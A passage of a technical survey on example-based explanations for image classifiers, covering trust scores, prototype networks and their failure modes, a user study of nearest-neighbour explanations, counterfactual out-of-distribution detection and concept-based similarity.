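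If a picture labelled dog is at distance 3 from the nearest dog image and 6 from the nearest image of any other class, the score is 6/3 = 2. If the distances are 4 and 2, the score is 2/4 = 0.5, so the label may be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it disagrees. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label where even the best classifier often errs. In their experiments on data with few dimensions, the score separated right from wrong labels better than the classifier's own confidence did. On images it gave little or no improvement, whichever of the later layers they used, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

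The ratio is also a poor test of whether an image is OOD. An image at a distance of 300 from the nearest dog and 600 from everything else scores 2, the same as the first example, although it is a hundred times farther from the training data.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks build the comparison into the model. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe the best-known one, ProtoPNet. It divides an image's features into a grid and compares every position with a set of learned prototypes for each class. After training, each prototype is identical to the features of a patch from a real training image, so a user can look at the patch. The similarity of a position z to a prototype p is

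s = log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)],

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the class scores from these values alone. The similarities therefore explain the label by design, and a user might read "this bird's head looks like that bird's head".

Hoffmann and colleagues show that this reading can be wrong in both directions. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to see to bird photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The network then matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with high similarity. It still labelled all the altered photographs correctly, so a user who checked only the labels would not have noticed the mismatch.

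In the other experiment, which needed no attack, they saved the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the images came from different sources. When they replaced compressed test images of those species with the originals, which look nearly the same to people, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply, and accuracy fell too. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but the prototypes displayed to users showed only birds.

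These experiments show that failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more stable but reduced accuracy somewhat. The JPEG result is still a problem for every method in this section, because an explanation can identify the right training image without showing what makes it similar, so people may guess wrong.

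### Whether neighbours help people

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a prediction. They showed 320 members of the public an image with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, by L2 distance in the network's last convolutional layer. Others saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered most for the label, made by GradCAM or by extremal perturbation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

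| Shown with the image and label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and three nearest images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, participants who saw neighbours did best, and significantly better than those who saw GradCAM heatmaps. On dog breeds, participants who saw neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw confidence alone.

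The choice of neighbours may explain the difference. All three came from the predicted class, so a wrong label was always shown with three examples that seemed to support it. Most people can see that a picture of a parrot doesn't match three pictures of a lorikeet if the birds look different enough, but few can tell similar breeds of dog apart. Also showing the nearest images from the second most likely class might have helped, but the study didn't test this.

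All the scores on dog breeds are low. Nguyen and colleagues used equal numbers of correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and adversarial images, and the adversarial images were also wrongly labelled. If participants saw the three kinds equally often, someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. In ordinary use most labels are correct, so the researchers also estimated accuracy for the usual mix of images, without the adversarial ones. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, compared with 80.8% for accepting every label above a fixed confidence. On dogs, people who saw the confidence did worse than that rule, whether or not they also saw a heatmap.

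Neighbours can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report that people had more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by important features. That extra confidence would have been misplaced on the dog task.

### Explaining by differences

A list of neighbours shows what an image has in common with the training data, but for an unusual image the differences may matter more. One way to find them is to subtract the closest point on the training data's convex hull from the image. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that what remains often belongs to the main object.

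Yousefzadeh also gives a feature-space example, using a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird with parallel wires above and below it. No similar wires appear in the training images. The photograph's features were 2.14 from the hull but only 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary, so a small change could have altered the label. When he edited out the wires, the distance to the hull fell to 0.61 and the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23. This is stronger evidence than a list of similar birds would be, because he changed the suspected cause and measured again, but it comes from only one picture.

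A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change that would give an image another label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses counterfactuals both to detect OOD images and to explain the decision. The method finds a counterfactual in the last hidden layer for each class other than the predicted one, averages the distances from the image to these counterfactuals, and divides by the distance from the image to the mean of the training data. A low score marks the image as OOD, on the theory that unfamiliar images lie close to decision boundaries.

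That theory doesn't hold for every OOD image. In the earlier example, with one feature and class means at 3 and −3, the boundary and the overall mean are both at 0. A typical image at 3 and a very unusual one at 30 would therefore both score 1 (3/3 and 30/30). In their experiments, however, Stoica and colleagues used methods based on nearest neighbours to search for counterfactuals. If the counterfactual is a training image of the other class at −3, the scores are 6/3 = 2 and 33/30 = 1.1, and the second image's lower score correctly identifies it as more unusual.

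With CIFAR-100 as the training data, their better search method had an average AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.829 for ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. The advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, where their two search methods reached 0.935 and 0.913 and the best competing method reached 0.934.

Counterfactuals can be hard to show to people. In pixel space, the closest image with another label usually looks the same as the original. In feature space, the closest point on the decision boundary is only a list of numbers. Yousefzadeh constructed an image to match such a point for a photograph of a cat, and it looked very different from the photograph.

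### Splitting similarity into named concepts

The JPEG experiment suggests that users need to know in what way two images are similar. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues address this for pictures of clothes in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, a 2026 conference paper. They rewrite each image's DINOv3 features as a combination of learned concepts, such as stripes or long sleeves, and compare images by the cosine similarity of their concept strengths. People name the concepts by looking at them, and can then change how much each one counts.

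Suppose one shirt has strengths of 0.8 for stripes, 0 for flowers and 0.6 for long sleeves, and another has 0, 0.8 and 0.6. Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all of it due to the sleeves. If a user sets the weights of stripes and flowers to zero, the similarity rises to 1. In the paper's tests, striped and plain clothes had an average similarity of 0.55. Ignoring the relevant concepts raised the average to 0.72, and using only those concepts lowered it to 0.40.

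The method gave a picture with inverted colours a similarity of 0.956 to the original, so no concept seems to have captured that change. The researchers selected 59 of 100 concepts by hand and have not yet compared the results with human judgements. The concepts also describe DINOv3's features, so explaining a classifier's label would require finding concepts in the classifier's own features. Some of those, such as traces of compression, might be hard to recognise or name.

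### Convincing neighbours and faithful neighbours

A distance close to human judgement, such as DreamSim, gives neighbours that people will accept as similar, while the classifier's own features give neighbours that better reflect its computation. When the classifier relies on something people don't notice, no single set of neighbours can both look similar to people and reflect that computation. For the networks trained on compressed pictures of birds, DreamSim would probably pick birds that look alike, but a measure that reflects the network's computation might pick other compressed images, including birds that look quite different.

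The argument for convincing neighbours is that people have to be able to use an explanation. Hanawa and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They argue that users who see a nonsensical neighbour will assume the model is wrong and may reject a correct label. Some users also don't need to know how the model works. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan may learn more from past scans that a doctor would consider similar, along with their confirmed diagnoses, than from the scans that most affected the model's score. The similar scans are evidence about the patient even if the model never used them.

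The argument for faithful neighbours is that a convincing explanation of a wrong label does harm, as the dog-breed results suggest. Someone looking for faults in a model needs to see what it responds to, even if this looks strange. The four mislabelled antelope pictures were useful because they had affected the scores, and a search for the most similar-looking antelopes might have missed them. An odd neighbour can also be the first sign that a model relies on compression or on the background, and a measure chosen to please users would hide that sign.

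Choosing neighbours that users find convincing is justified only if users know that they are seeing similar cases, not the model's reasons. If users are told that "the model chose this label because of these images", the neighbours have to come from the model's own computation. Even then, only changing the image or the training data can confirm what affected the prediction.
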